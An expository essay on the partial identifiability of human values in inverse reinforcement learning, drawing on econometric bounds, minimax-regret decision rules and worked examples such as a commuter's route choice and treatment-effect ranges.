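# Acting safely when human values are only partially identified

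## What it means for values to be partially identified

A person's values are partially identified when even unlimited evidence of a given kind would rule out some accounts of what the person wants but leave several others possible. The term comes from econometrics, the statistical branch of economics, where the unknown is usually a quantity such as the effect of a policy. AI researchers adopted the term because they hope to build systems that observe how people behave, infer what they want, and act accordingly.

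Suppose somebody drives to work every morning on a coast road that takes 40 minutes on average, when the motorway takes 25. A navigation assistant has a log of every trip and must suggest routes from now on. Perhaps the driver likes the view, is afraid of motorways, or has never noticed this one and would gladly save 15 minutes. The log fits all three explanations equally well, but they call for different suggestions.

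### The terms, applied to the drive

A reward function is a rule that gives each state or action a number, used here to model what a person values. Suppose that, for the driver, each minute on the road subtracts one point, the sea view adds *v* points and the unpleasantness of the motorway subtracts *f* points. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. This driver's policy is to turn towards the coast at the junction.

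The return of a trip is the sum of the rewards along it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) uses the standard version, in which later rewards count for less: G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, with γ between 0 and 1. The discount hardly matters for a single commute, so this example omits it. Expected return is the average return over chance events such as traffic. The coast road has an expected return of *v* − 40, and the motorway has −25 − *f*.

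Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a policy with a high expected return. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward function from behaviour. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Steinhardt and Evans give the example of an expert driver, where the algorithm is used to infer what the driver was trying to achieve from the driver's signals to the steering wheel and brake.

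To infer a person's reward function from their behaviour, the algorithm needs some account of how reward produces behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) use "planner" to mean the map from a person's reward function to their policy, including their biases and mistakes. The commuter's planner might be "compare every road and take the best" or "take the best of the roads you know". The algorithm observes only the policy and has to guess both the planner and the reward function.

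An assistant that only had to repeat the coast road could copy the log and would need none of this. But as Christiano points out in a post on the same forum, copying can't take an assistant beyond what the person already does. Much of the appeal of such systems is that they could do better than people, or act in situations where people have never acted. To do that, the assistant needs to know which parts of the person's behaviour to keep and which to correct.

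Now suppose the observer assumes that the driver knows both roads and picks the better one. Choosing the coast then means that *v* − 40 ≥ −25 − *f*, or *v* + *f* ≥ 15. A driver who loves the view (*v* = 20, *f* = 0) satisfies this inequality, as does one who dreads the motorway (*v* = 0, *f* = 20), and so does any mixture that adds up to 15 or more. The identified set is the collection of all reward functions that fit the data and the assumptions. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) calls it the feasible set, the common name in work on reward learning, and builds it in the same way. Each piece of feedback becomes a constraint on the unknown reward, and the set contains every reward function that satisfies all of the constraints.

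### What more data can and cannot settle

After one week, the assistant has good reason to be unsure even about the policy, because the motorway may have been closed for repairs or the driver may have been dropping a child at school. By the thousandth morning, the assistant can predict the turn at the junction with near certainty, and each new morning after that only gives it the inequality it already had, *v* + *f* ≥ 15.

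Econometricians have long distinguished statistical imprecision from identification problems. Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, traces the distinction to Tjalling Koopmans, who asked in 1949 what an observer would still not know even with exact knowledge of the probability distribution that generates the data. A larger sample reduces statistical imprecision but not an identification problem. Manski names only two things that ease the latter, stronger assumptions or a different kind of data.

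*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that anyone with an identification problem faces a decision under ambiguity, meaning they can list the possibilities but have no probability distribution over them.

In work on learning values, Christiano uses the same thought experiment, supposing that we have unlimited computing power and a complete lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. He calls the task of working out from this table what the person wants, even roughly, the "easy goal inference problem", and he considers it wide open. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit Stuart Russell with noting as early as 1998 that perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward function.

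### Where the remaining ambiguity comes from

Some of the ambiguity has no effect on the assistant's choices. If the assistant counts seconds instead of minutes and also multiplies the value of the view and the dislike of the motorway by 60, every number changes but its choices stay the same. Adding 100 points to every trip doesn't change them either. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare this to stating a reward in dollars or in cents, and regard it as a superficial matter of representation. They are plainly right for any single reward function, but a rule that compares numbers across candidate reward functions needs a common unit before the comparison means anything. In the example, the unit is a minute of driving.

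A more serious source is situations nobody has observed. Suppose a back road opens that takes 30 minutes and has neither a view nor a motorway. The driver who loves the view (*v* = 20) gets −20 from the coast and −30 from the back road, so he keeps taking the coast. The driver who dreads the motorway gets −40 from the coast and −30 from the back road, so he switches. Both preferred the coast by exactly five points when choosing between the original two roads, so we could not have told them apart from any record of that choice.

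Amin and Singh illustrate the problem with an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square *x* and passes a square *y* on the way. The agent may value only *x*, or it may also value *y*, though slightly less. Moving the walls and observing the agent again can separate the two explanations, but such changes are not always practical. Hardly anyone can rebuild a road network to see what one commuter does, for example, and Amin and Singh think it unrealistic to suppose that a learner can alter an agent's environment at will.

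Both of these sources exist even if people choose perfectly. Unknown human error is a third. The driver who never noticed the motorway and only wants to arrive has *v* = 0 and *f* = 0, which violates the inequality *v* + *f* ≥ 15. The observer derived that inequality by assuming that the driver had compared both roads, and so ruled out the driver's true values.

A new road doesn't necessarily help either, because someone who overlooked a motorway may also overlook the back road. If the assistant asks, the person may misremember or rationalise, so the answer is one more piece of behaviour that the assistant needs a planner to interpret.

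Steinhardt and Evans describe a case much like the commuter's, in which someone walks to a café that has already closed. An algorithm that assumes the person knew the opening hours will infer that they wanted a walk.

They also describe a simulation in which a person called Alice has nine days to finish a tedious piece of work and leaves it until the last day. One model assumed that she chose optimally apart from random noise. After six days of delay, it assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the work. Another model, which allowed for hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to give outsized weight to what is immediate, never assigned such a high probability to that explanation. The models received the same observations but reached different conclusions about Alice's values because they made different allowances for her mistakes.

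Armstrong and Mindermann consider this ambiguity worse than the others because it can remain even after we observe a person in many environments. Removing it requires what they call a normative assumption, which links behaviour to values and cannot be confirmed from behaviour alone. They prove that without any such assumption, behaviour cannot rule out any reward function.

The assumptions used in practice are simple, mostly some version of "people choose well, with noise". In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse (2025) notes that a full account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology, and concludes that any usable model will be partly wrong. Such an error is called a misspecification, and it can exclude the true reward function from the identified set,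 as it did with the driver who never noticed the motorway.

### Choosing one reward function or keeping the set

Researchers usually try to shrink the set of candidate reward functions until one remains, by collecting more feedback, adding assumptions, or preferring the simplest candidate. This can work well in narrow settings. Christiano grants that people are often close enough to rational for a simple model of their errors to be adequate, and gives the example of driving from one place to another. He doubts that this extends to designing a city or running a company.

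A preference for simplicity needs its own defence. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, cites the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote in 1953 that the choice among hypotheses that fit equally well "must to some extent be arbitrary". Manski remarks that Friedman never explained why a scientist should choose only one. He knows of no serious reason to think simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, and asks whether picking the simplest leads to good decisions, a question he believes philosophers of science have not addressed. Simplicity would also do little to help the navigation assistant choose between "likes the view" and "fears the motorway", because each needs one number other than zero.

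According to Lazzati and Metelli, most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward function from the feasible set and treat it as the true one. They object that there is no reason to expect the resulting choice to be good under the true reward, and that the method gives no estimate of how bad it might be. An assistant that settles on "likes the view" will keep sending the driver along the coast. If the driver had just never noticed the motorway, that route adds 15 minutes every morning, and nobody could detect the error from the log.

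The alternative is to keep the whole set and look for an action acceptable under every member. Following earlier work by Manski, Skalse and colleagues describe what remains ambiguous under given assumptions instead of adding assumptions until the ambiguity disappears. Lazzati and Metelli go on to address how to choose an action.

Both steps still rely on assumptions. The set depends on what the observer assumed about the planner, and weaker assumptions make it larger. But the approach avoids the final, unsupported step of narrowing several candidates to one.

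### Why the guarantee concerns the worst case

The question is when keeping the whole set of candidates and acting robustly yields an agent that is both safe and useful. Safety here means a guarantee that holds whichever candidate is true. If the assistant has good grounds for assigning a probability to each candidate, this guarantee is needlessly pessimistic, and the assistant should do what is best on average. But all the candidates predict the log equally well, so logging more trips never changes the relative odds the designer chose at the start. Acting on those odds can still produce bad results for a person whose actual values got a low weight, even if the average result is good.

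Suppose the set has three members, and the assistant can suggest any of the three roads. The table shows how many points each suggestion would lose compared with that driver's best road, if the driver follows the advice.

| If the driver… | Coast road | Motorway | Back road |
|---|---|---|---|
| likes the view (*v* = 20, *f* = 0) | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| fears the motorway (*v* = 0, *f* = 20) | 10 | 15 | 0 |
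| never noticed the motorway (*v* = 0, *f* = 0) | 15 | 0 | 5 |

No road is best in every row, but the back road never loses more than 10 points, while each of the others can lose 15. Comparing the columns by their largest loss is one rule among several. It lets the assistant guarantee a loss of at most 10 points without knowing which driver it serves. Lazzati and Metelli state this generally: if the true reward function is in the set, an action's true loss cannot exceed its largest loss under any member of the set.

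That guarantee fails if the true reward function is not in the set. For instance, the driver may take the coast road to pass their mother's house, which would also be a reason to avoid the back road. Even when the guarantee holds, it can be useless. Lazzati and Metelli warn that the action with the smallest worst-case loss may still lose too much when the task requires more knowledge of the reward than the feedback provides.

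In the commute example, suppose the view could be worth any number of points from zero upwards, and the motorway could be unpleasant to any degree. The set now includes drivers for whom leaving the coast would be a disaster, so the possible losses from the back road and the motorway are both unlimited. Only the coast road still has a finite worst case, a loss of 15 points, so the assistant suggests the drive the person was already making.

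## Partial identification in econometrics

The commuter's possible losses were unlimited because nothing capped the value of the sea view. Economists have the same problem when they compare medical treatments or social programmes, because nobody can observe how a patient would have done on a treatment they did not take. Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, has studied since the late 1980s what can still be learned without observing those outcomes.

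Economists usually choose assumptions strong enough to produce a single number, then report that number with a margin of sampling error. Manski instead starts from assumptions that hardly anyone would dispute and reports the range of values consistent with them and the data. He then adds stronger assumptions one at a time and shows how far each narrows the range. Readers can use the narrowest range whose assumptions they find plausible.

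### Bounds on a treatment effect

Suppose 60% of a population took treatment A, and 70% of them recovered. The other 40% took treatment B, and 50% of them recovered. A health authority wants to know what share of the population would recover if everyone took A.

The authority knows that 70% of the people who took A recovered. They make up 60% of the population, so they contribute 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 to the recovery rate if everyone took A. The authority has no record of how the other 40% would have fared on A, and anywhere from none to all of them could have recovered. The recovery rate if everyone took A therefore lies between 0.42 and 0.42 + 0.40 = 0.82. By the same reasoning, the rate if everyone took B lies between 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 and 0.20 + 0.60 = 0.80.

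Manski writes the general bound for any outcome between 0 and 1 as follows, where *t* is a treatment, *z* is the treatment a person took, *y* is the outcome they had and *y*(*t*) is the outcome they would have on *t*:

E[*y* | *z* = *t*] · P(*z* = *t*) ≤ E[*y*(*t*)] ≤ E[*y* | *z* = *t*] · P(*z* = *t*) + P(*z* ≠ *t*)

The width of the bound is P(*z* ≠ *t*), the share of people who took something other than *t*. The bound requires the outcome to have a known minimum and maximum, because otherwise the unseen outcomes, and therefore the average, could be any number.

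The effect of A over B is at least the worst case for A minus the best case for B, which is 0.42 − 0.80 = −0.38, and at most the best case for A minus the worst case for B, which is 0.82 − 0.20 = 0.62.

This range always has a width of 1. The range for A is as wide as the share of people who took B, the range for B is as wide as the share who took A, and the two shares add up to 1.

The range also always includes zero. Its upper end is the share of people who took A and recovered (0.42) plus the share who took B and didn't recover (0.20), so it can't be negative. Its lower end is −(0.18 + 0.20), where 0.18 is the share who took A and didn't recover and 0.20 is the share who took B and recovered, so it can't be positive. Before seeing any data, the authority knew only that the effect was between −1 and 1. The data halve that range, but without further assumptions they can't establish which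 treatment is better, even with records for a million patients.

### What stronger assumptions add

The authority might also assume that A never hurts anyone, meaning that everyone who would recover on B would also recover on A. The 20% who took B and recovered would then have recovered on A too, so at least 62% of the population would recover if everyone took A. The 18% who took A without recovering would not have recovered on B, so at most 62% would recover if everyone took B. The lower bound on the effect rises from −0.38 to 0, and the upper bound stays at 0.62.

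Someone else could assume that B never hurts anyone and conclude from the same records that the effect is between −0.38 and 0. No data of this kind can refute either assumption, because the original range always includes zero.

A more common assumption is that the missing outcomes resemble the observed ones, so the people who took B would have recovered on A at the same 70% rate. The effect is then exactly 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20. This assumption is highly credible in a randomised trial that everyone completes, because chance alone decided who took which treatment. It is much less credible in ordinary medical records, because doctors may have given B mostly to sicker patients, and part of the 0.20 would then reflect how ill people were to begin with.

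Many assumptions narrow the range of possible values without reducing it to a single number. Manski gives an example with three clinicians, whose records separately place a treatment's survival probability in [0.4, 0.7], [0.2, 0.6] and [0.5, 1]. If the three clinicians' patients would respond equally well on average, the true probability must lie in all three ranges, which leaves [0.5, 0.6]. The second range sets the upper bound and the third sets the lower, so the first contributes nothing even though it is the narrowest.

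In 2003 Manski named the general trade-off the law of decreasing credibility: "the credibility of inference decreases with the strength of the ...". This is partly a matter of logic, since two assumptions are never more likely to be true together than either is alone. The law doesn't specify how fast credibility falls, which Manski leaves to the researcher's judgement. He also admits that "credibility" is hard to define, noting that the *Oxford English Dictionary* defines "credible" as "believable" and "believable" as "credible".

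Critics usually complain that such ranges are too wide to use. In 1954 the statisticians Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey proposed a similarly cautious way to handle people who don't answer surveys, which allowed for the largest error their missing answers could cause. Cochran later decided that the resulting figures were too large to be useful. Manski answers that a wide range shows how little the data and credible assumptions establish, and that researchers should accept this. He calls the temptation to assume more than one can defend "the lure of incredible certitude".

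He also objects to researchers who get a precise answer by changing the question. Some, for example, estimate a treatment's effect only on people whose treatment would change if some outside factor changed, because they can identify that effect. Advocates credit these methods with a "credibility revolution", and the estimates may well be credible for the group they describe. But a health authority choosing for everyone needs to know the effect on the whole population.

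### Acting on a range

The authority still has to prescribe something. Under maximin, it compares the worst cases, 0.42 for A and 0.20 for B, and gives everyone A. Under minimax regret, it compares the most each choice could lose relative to the better treatment, which is 0.38 if everyone gets A and 0.62 if everyone gets B.

The authority may also be able to split the population, giving A to a share *a* of people and B to the rest. If B is better by 0.38, the authority loses 0.38*a*. If A is better by 0.62, it loses 0.62(1 − *a*). Raising *a* increases the first loss and reduces the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at *a* = 0.62. Under minimax regret, the authority therefore gives A to 62% of people and B to 38%, with a maximum regret of 0.62 × 0.38, or about 0.24.

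The range for the effect always has width 1, so the share that gets A equals the upper end of the range. If we call that end *u*, the maximum regret is *u*(1 − *u*), which never exceeds 0.25. An authority that can't tell which treatment is better can therefore guarantee a recovery rate within 25 percentage points of what the better treatment would achieve. If it had to give everyone the same treatment, the best it could guarantee in advance would be a rate within 50 points.

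Manski compares splitting patients between two treatments to not putting all your eggs in one basket. But whenever the treatments differ, some patients certainly get the worse one. The guarantee is also less useful when there is only one patient, because the split becomes a weighted coin toss. The expected loss over possible tosses is still at most 0.24, but the patient receives only one treatment and may bear the full loss.

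The earlier assumptions change the decision as well as the estimate. An authority that assumes A never hurts anyone can give everyone A with no regret, while one that assumes B never hurts anyone can do the same with B. An authority that accepts the 0.20 estimate also gives everyone A, expecting to gain 20 percentage points, but it could lose 38 if the assumption behind that estimate is wrong.

Minimax regret also works when the uncertainty is about which scientific model is correct. Manski and two co-authors applied it to climate policy in 2021, arguing that the historical record doesn't single out a best climate model. They treated each credible model as possibly correct and weighed the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming.

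### When the data are noisy as well

So far the authority has known the recovery rates exactly. In practice it has only a sample, so it faces sampling error in addition to the identification problem.

Suppose a trial in one region finds that a new programme raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points, with a standard error of 2 points. Officials in another region are deciding whether to adopt it, but its effect there could differ from its effect in the trial region by up to *k* points in either direction. A larger trial would reduce the standard error but not *k*.

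Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, reviews when officials in this position should follow the data, discount them or ignore them. The benchmark is a result that the econometrician Jörg Stoye published in 2012. It judges a decision rule by its expected regret, averaged over all the samples the trial might have produced, in whichever possible state of the world makes that average worst. If σ is the standard error, the minimax-regret rule has three parts:

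- If *k* is at most √(π/2) · σ, or about 1.25σ, adopt the programme whenever the estimate is positive.
- If *k* is larger than that, adopt it with probability Φ(estimate / √((2/π)*k*² − σ²)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.
- If *k* is so large that the trial cannot limit the effect at all, toss a fair coin.

With a standard error of 2 points, the first part applies up to a *k* of about 2.5.

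| Possible difference between regions (*k*) | Probability of adopting after an estimate of +10 |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 100% |
| 8 points | 95% |
| 30 points | 66% |
| 100 points | 50% |

The rule randomises to guard against the case where the effect in the trial region is barely above zero and the effect at home is *k* points lower. If the trial is very precise, officials who follow the sign of the estimate will then almost always adopt a harmful programme. If the trial is noisy, the sign is already nearly random, which limits the expected loss. Stoye's formula amounts to adding random noise to the estimate until the total variance reaches (2/π)*k*², so it adds none when the trial is noisy enough already. A bigger trial therefore lowers the value of *k* at which randomising begins, but doesn't remove the need to randomise.

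*Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (Yata, 2023) extends this result to a much wider class of choices between two policies. The data can consist of many measurements, and the unknown can be an entire curve, provided the errors are normal with known variance and the set of possible unknowns is convex and symmetric around zero. Yata derives an exact minimax-regret rule for any sample size. The rule combines the measurements into one weighted sum and, as before, randomises only when the identified set is large relative to the sampling error.

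Yata applies the rule to a programme in Burkina Faso that built primary schools in 132 villages. The education ministry had scored 293 villages and picked the highest. Comparing villages near the cutoff identifies the effect of a school there, but the effect in lower-scoring villages is only partially identified. Yata assumes a limit on how fast average enrolment changes with the score, and asks whether to build in the top 20% of the villages that missed out. Across a plausible range of limits, the rule implies that the extra schools would not be cost-effective.

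Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2025), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, prove that when the identified set is large enough, there are infinitely many minimax-regret rules, and every one of them randomises for at least some data. *Epsilon-Minimax Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems* (2025) puts the threshold in the simple case at *k* = √(π/2) · σ, which is also where Stoye's rule begins to randomise. Two officials could therefore both follow minimax regret and make different decisions from the same trial.

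The other standard criteria do worse. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every possible state and better in some. Statisticians normally use this to weed out bad rules, but Montiel Olea and colleagues show that every rule is admissible here, even "adopt the programme only if the trial found harm". Over a range of trial effects, the effect at home could be positive or negative. A rule that adopted the programme more often than another in that range would do worse if the home effect were negative, and one that adopted it less often would do worse if the effect were positive. For one rule to beat another, the two would therefore have to adopt equally often on average at every trial effect in the range, and with normally distributed data this makes them identical.

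Under maximin, officials always keep the status quo, whatever the sample shows. They choose a rule before seeing the sample, so the worst state is always one in which the programme is harmful, and any chance of adopting it makes the expected outcome in that state worse. In the treatment example, the maximin choice of A did depend on the recovery rates, because the authority already knew them and considered only the states that fitted them.

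There are many minimax-regret rules, and Montiel Olea and colleagues recommend the one that randomises least often. When *k* is above the threshold, it randomises only if the estimated range for the effect includes both positive and negative values, and not always then. In the table's second row the estimated range is 2 to 18 points, so this rule always adopts the programme, whereas Stoye's adopts it only 95% of the time. The rule that randomises least seems preferable to me, and it has the same worst-case guarantee.

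*Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification* (2026) reaches a similar recommendation for the simple case. Among a large class of minimax-regret rules, it singles out the one that lets officials take the estimate at face value over the widest range of results. It also proves that every rule must sometimes randomise once *k* is large relative to σ.

With a very large dataset, sampling error hardly matters, and *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2026) recommends solving the problem as if the estimates were exact. The health authority arrived at 62% this way. The shortcut is less safe with moderate samples. Opocher describes work by Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide showing that it can be suboptimal, because a small change in an estimate can change which state is the worst. They instead average the worst-case loss over the plausible values of the quantities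 the data identify, and choose the action with the lowest average.

Opocher also doubts that officials will use randomised rules much, because it is hard to imagine a government assigning a programme to its whole population by lottery. The objection is fair, but officials who refuse to randomise give up some of the guarantee.

### Bounds on preferences for income and leisure

In the treatment example, everyone agreed that recovery was good, but they didn't know what would cause it. Economists who study taxes also have to work out what people want. In *Identification of income–leisure preferences and evaluation of income tax policy*, Manski (2014) asks how much people's working hours reveal about how they value money against free time.

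Standard theory assumes only that people want more income and more leisure. A higher tax rate could make someone work less, because an hour off now means less lost pay, or work more, to make up the lost income, and the theory doesn't predict which. Most recent studies conclude that higher taxes reduce work, though Manski notes that prominent economists in the 1920s held the opposite view. He suspects that the recent conclusion partly reflects the studies' models, which generally assume that hours worked move in one direction as take-home pay rises and that everyone in a broad group responds alike.

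Suppose a government taxes income at 15% up to $50,000 and 25% above that, and considers a flat rate of 20%. Both schedules take $20,000 from an income of $100,000, but the flat tax takes less from higher incomes and more from lower ones. Consider someone who could earn $150,000 working full time and now works more than two-thirds of the time. They would keep more money under the flat tax for the same hours. If they cut back to less than two-thirds, they would keep less than they could for those hours today, and they already choose not to work those hours. We can therefore predict that they would keep working at least two-thirds of the time and be better off. If they now work less than two-thirds of the time, we can't predict from their past choices what their new hours would be or whether they would gain.

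Manski counts the possible preferences in a small version of this problem, with two wage levels, two tax schedules and a choice between full-time and half-time work. That makes eight combinations of income and leisure, which a person could rank in 40,320 ways. Assuming that people prefer more income and more leisure leaves only 53 rankings. But those rankings still differ on whether full-time pay is worth the lost leisure, which is what the government needs to know.

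He then simulates a population with eight wage levels to see how well different assumptions predict tax revenue. The current tax is 20% on income up to $100,000 and 30% above that, and raises $7,652 per person. A flat 25% tax would raise $9,211. An analyst who sees only wages and current hours gets the following ranges.

| Assumptions, each added to those above | Predicted revenue per person under the flat tax |
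|---|---|
| People prefer more income and more leisure | $593 to $18,969 |
| People within each of two broad wage groups have the same mix of preferences | $3,744 to $14,149 |
| Everyone's preferences follow a standard formula, with personal parameters | $6,883 to $10,444 |
| Everyone in a wage group trades income for leisure equally readily | No preferences fit the data |

Even the third range includes the current revenue of $7,652, so the analyst still can't tell whether the reform would raise it. The fourth assumption is false in the simulated population, and the analyst can detect this because the identified set is empty. If even a few preferences had fit both the false assumption and the data, the analyst would have seen a narrow range and no sign that anything was wrong.

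Manski concludes that economists don't know enough about preferences to rank tax policies credibly. They can predict revenue only within a range, and they can't work out how a policy would affect people's welfare without knowing how those people value leisure. A government can still discard any policy that is worse than another under every preference that hasn't been ruled out, but it needs a rule such as maximin or minimax regret to choose among the rest. To rule out more preferences, Manski suggests observing the same people under several wages or tax schedules, randomising tax schedules, or asking people what they would do.

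### Ranking options only when choices agree

Manski's tax analysis assumes that people choose what is best for them. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes a way to compare options when people's choices are inconsistent. Roughly, it ranks *x* above *y* if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available.

An office worker can have salad, curry or a sandwich for Friday's lunch. She picks the salad when she orders on Monday, but the curry when she orders at noon on Friday. She never picks the sandwich if either of the others is available. The relation ranks the salad and the curry above the sandwich, but leaves them unranked against each other because her choices between them conflict.

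Bernheim and Rangel show that, under weak assumptions, these rankings never form a cycle, so a finite menu always has at least one option that no other option beats. They also show that no other criterion can rank more pairs without overruling some of the person's choices. To rank the salad above the curry, for example, an adviser would have to declare the Friday order a mistake.

How much stays unranked depends on how often the person's choices conflict. An earlier version, *Beyond Revealed Preference: Choice Theoretic Foundations for Behavioral Welfare Economics*, presents standard welfare economics as the special case in which choices are fully consistent, and as the limit when inconsistencies are small. At the other extreme, if someone reverses every choice when the circumstances change, the relation ranks nothing. The relation also gives only an order, without numbers, so it can't by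 itself support minimax regret, which requires knowing how much each option would lose.

Bernheim explains that the framework defines welfare directly in terms of choice, without trying to infer a person's well-being or underlying objectives. This avoids having to separate what people want from the mistakes they make, but the resulting ranking can reflect those mistakes. The driver who never noticed the motorway took the coast road every morning while the motorway was open, so the relation ranks the coast road higher, even though he would gladly save the 15 minutes. Bernheim and Rangel allow for refinements, and an adviser could set aside choices the driver made in ignorance, but the adviser would need to know which choices those were, and the driver's log doesn't show this.

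## Which ambiguities about reward change what an agent should do

Bernheim and Rangel analyze only a person's choices, whereas researchers in reward learning try to infer the reward functions behind them. Several reward functions nearly always fit the same choices. Sometimes they all recommend the same action, and then the agent loses nothing by not knowing which is true.

### Turning behaviour into constraints

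A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of rewards, and the weights depend on how often and how soon the policy makes each move. If the observer assumes that a person follows the best policy, each alternative policy gives one linear inequality in the rewards, because its return can't exceed the chosen policy's. For the driver with two roads, the inequality was *v* + *f* ≥ 15.

Comparisons give inequalities of the same kind. Suppose the assistant describes the 30-minute back road, and the driver says it sounds worse than the coast but better than the motorway. The first comparison means *v* − 40 ≥ −30, so *v* is at least 10. The second means −30 ≥ −25 − *f*, so *f* is at least 5.

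With several sources, the identified set is the intersection of the sets each source allows. Here the two answers already imply *v* + *f* ≥ 15, so the log of trips doesn't narrow the set further. If the driver had preferred the back road to the coast, *v* would be at most 10, and the log would then imply that *f* is at least 5.

People don't always give the same answer twice. The usual way to allow for this is the Boltzmann model, in which people pick the better option more reliably when the gap is larger:

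P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(G_A − G_B)))

G_A and G_B are the returns of the two options, and β measures how reliably the person chooses. Suppose β is 1 and the driver picks the coast over the back road in 75% of many repeated comparisons. The gap between the two returns must then be ln 3, or about 1.1 points, so *v* is about 11.1. Because the choices are noisy, the assistant can work out an exact value for *v*, where a consistent answer gave only an inequality.

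Skalse and colleagues point out that this advantage depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. If the driver pressed the wrong key a quarter of the time regardless of the roads, we could not infer the size of the gap from the same 75%.

### When every candidate gives the same answer

Skalse and colleagues treat a data source as a function *f* that takes a reward function and returns the data it would produce in unlimited quantity. This sorts reward functions into groups, and no amount of that data can separate two members of the same group. A use of the reward, such as computing an optimal policy, is another function *g*. The ambiguity is harmless for that use if

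*f*(R₁) = *f*(R₂) implies *g*(R₁) = *g*(R₂)

for every pair of reward functions. In other words, the use must give the same answer throughout each group.

The driver's log, for example, is consistent with both a love of the view and a dread of motorways. This ambiguity is harmless when choosing between the two original roads, but it could lead to the wrong choice once the back road opens.

Processing the data more cleverly can't reduce ambiguity about the reward, because anything computed from the data is at least as ambiguous as the data itself. A second source of data helps if it distinguishes between some reward functions that the first can't. But Skalse and colleagues find that most sources have similar ambiguities as long as the environment stays the same. Observing someone in a different environment is more promising.

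### Potential shaping, a harmless ambiguity

Suppose a courier can drive straight from a depot to a customer, or stop at a warehouse on the way. The direct drive earns 8 points. The detour earns nothing on the first leg and 10 points on the second. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the detour's return is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, one point more than the direct drive's.

Adding 90 points to the first leg and subtracting 100 from the second makes the rewards look completely different, but the detour's return is 90 + 0.9 × (−90) = 9, the same as before.

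This is an example of potential shaping. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, with zero for states that end the task, and change the reward for moving from state *s* to state *s′* by action *a* as follows:

R′(*s*, *a*, *s′*) = R(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

In the courier's case, Φ is 100 at the warehouse and zero at the depot and the customer. Each move adds the discounted potential of the state it reaches, and the next move subtracts the same amount. Along a route that starts in *s*₀, all the potential terms cancel except −Φ(*s*₀). The return of every route from *s*₀ therefore shifts by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. Skalse and colleagues credit Ng, Harada and Russell with introducing potential shaping in 1999.

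If people choose according to the Boltzmann model, an observer with unlimited data on their behaviour can determine the reward function up to potential shaping and one other transformation, which shifts reward between the possible outcomes of an action. Neither transformation changes how any two policies rank in the environment where the observer collected the data.

Perfect behaviour is less informative because it shows which actions are optimal but not how bad the others are. Skalse expects that two reward functions with the same best policy can rank the remaining policies very differently. This matters because reinforcement learning often finds a good policy rather than the best one, and the observer may not know which departures from the best policy would be disastrous.

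Even to identify the best policy, the observer must assume that when several actions are tied for best, the person sometimes takes each of them. Otherwise a reward of zero everywhere would fit any behaviour, since it makes every action optimal.

### A change of environment

Suppose a person can press a button or walk away. Walking away earns 1 point. The button leads to state 1 or state 2 with equal chance, and the episode ends there. The observer considers three possible pairs of rewards for the two states.

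| Rewards in states 1 and 2 | Value of pressing at first | Value once the button always leads to state 1 | Best choice then |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, −10) | 0 | 10 | Press |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | Walk away |
| (−10, 10) | 0 | −10 | Walk away |

With the original button, all three reward functions predict the same behaviour. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the person presses about 27% of the time. An agent that picks any of the three will correctly walk away. After somebody rewires the button, an agent that settled on (10, −10) will press it. If the true reward is (−10, 10), pressing scores 11 points less than walking away.

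From behaviour around the original button, an agent can learn only the average of the two rewards, but to evaluate the new button it needs the reward for state 1 alone. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if an action's outcome probabilities differ between the old and new environments, the old data are compatible with any expected reward for that action in the new one. The result covers every method that learns from perfect or Boltzmann behaviour.

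Skalse gives the example of an agent on a slippery grid. When it tries to step right, it moves right, up-right or down-right with equal chance. A reward of 3 for a straight step and 0 for a diagonal one averages 1 per attempt, and so does a reward of −3 for a straight step and 3 for a diagonal one. If the floor dries and every step goes straight, stepping right earns 3 under the first reward function and −3 under the second.

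Skalse proves that a reward function learned in one environment is not guaranteed to be roughly right in another, even if the probabilities differ only slightly. But the proof allows rewards of any size. If the button leads to state 1 with a 51% chance, the pair (10, −10) makes pressing worth only 0.2 points, so walking away is still best. Pressing becomes better only if the reward for state 1 exceeds 50. A designer who can justify capping that reward below 50 could safely reuse what the agent learned, at least after this small change.

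Another remedy is to assume that reward depends only on the state and the action, not on where the action leads. Skalse and colleagues show that this removes the freedom to shift reward between outcomes. But in a one-step choice like the button, it amounts to assuming that the person doesn't care which state follows. They caution that such an assumption may not be warranted.

The discount factor also has to stay the same. If it rises from 0.9 to 0.95, the detour has a return of 9.5 under the courier's original rewards, which beats the direct drive, but only 90 − 0.95 × 90 = 4.5 under the shaped rewards, which does not. The two reward functions were equivalent at 0.9, but at 0.95 they make different routes optimal.

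The next table summarises what unlimited data can settle, provided the observer has the right model of behaviour.

| Source of data | Best policy, same environment | Ranking of all policies, same environment | Best policy, new dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect behaviour, including every equally good action | Yes | No | No |
| Boltzmann behaviour | Yes | Yes | No |
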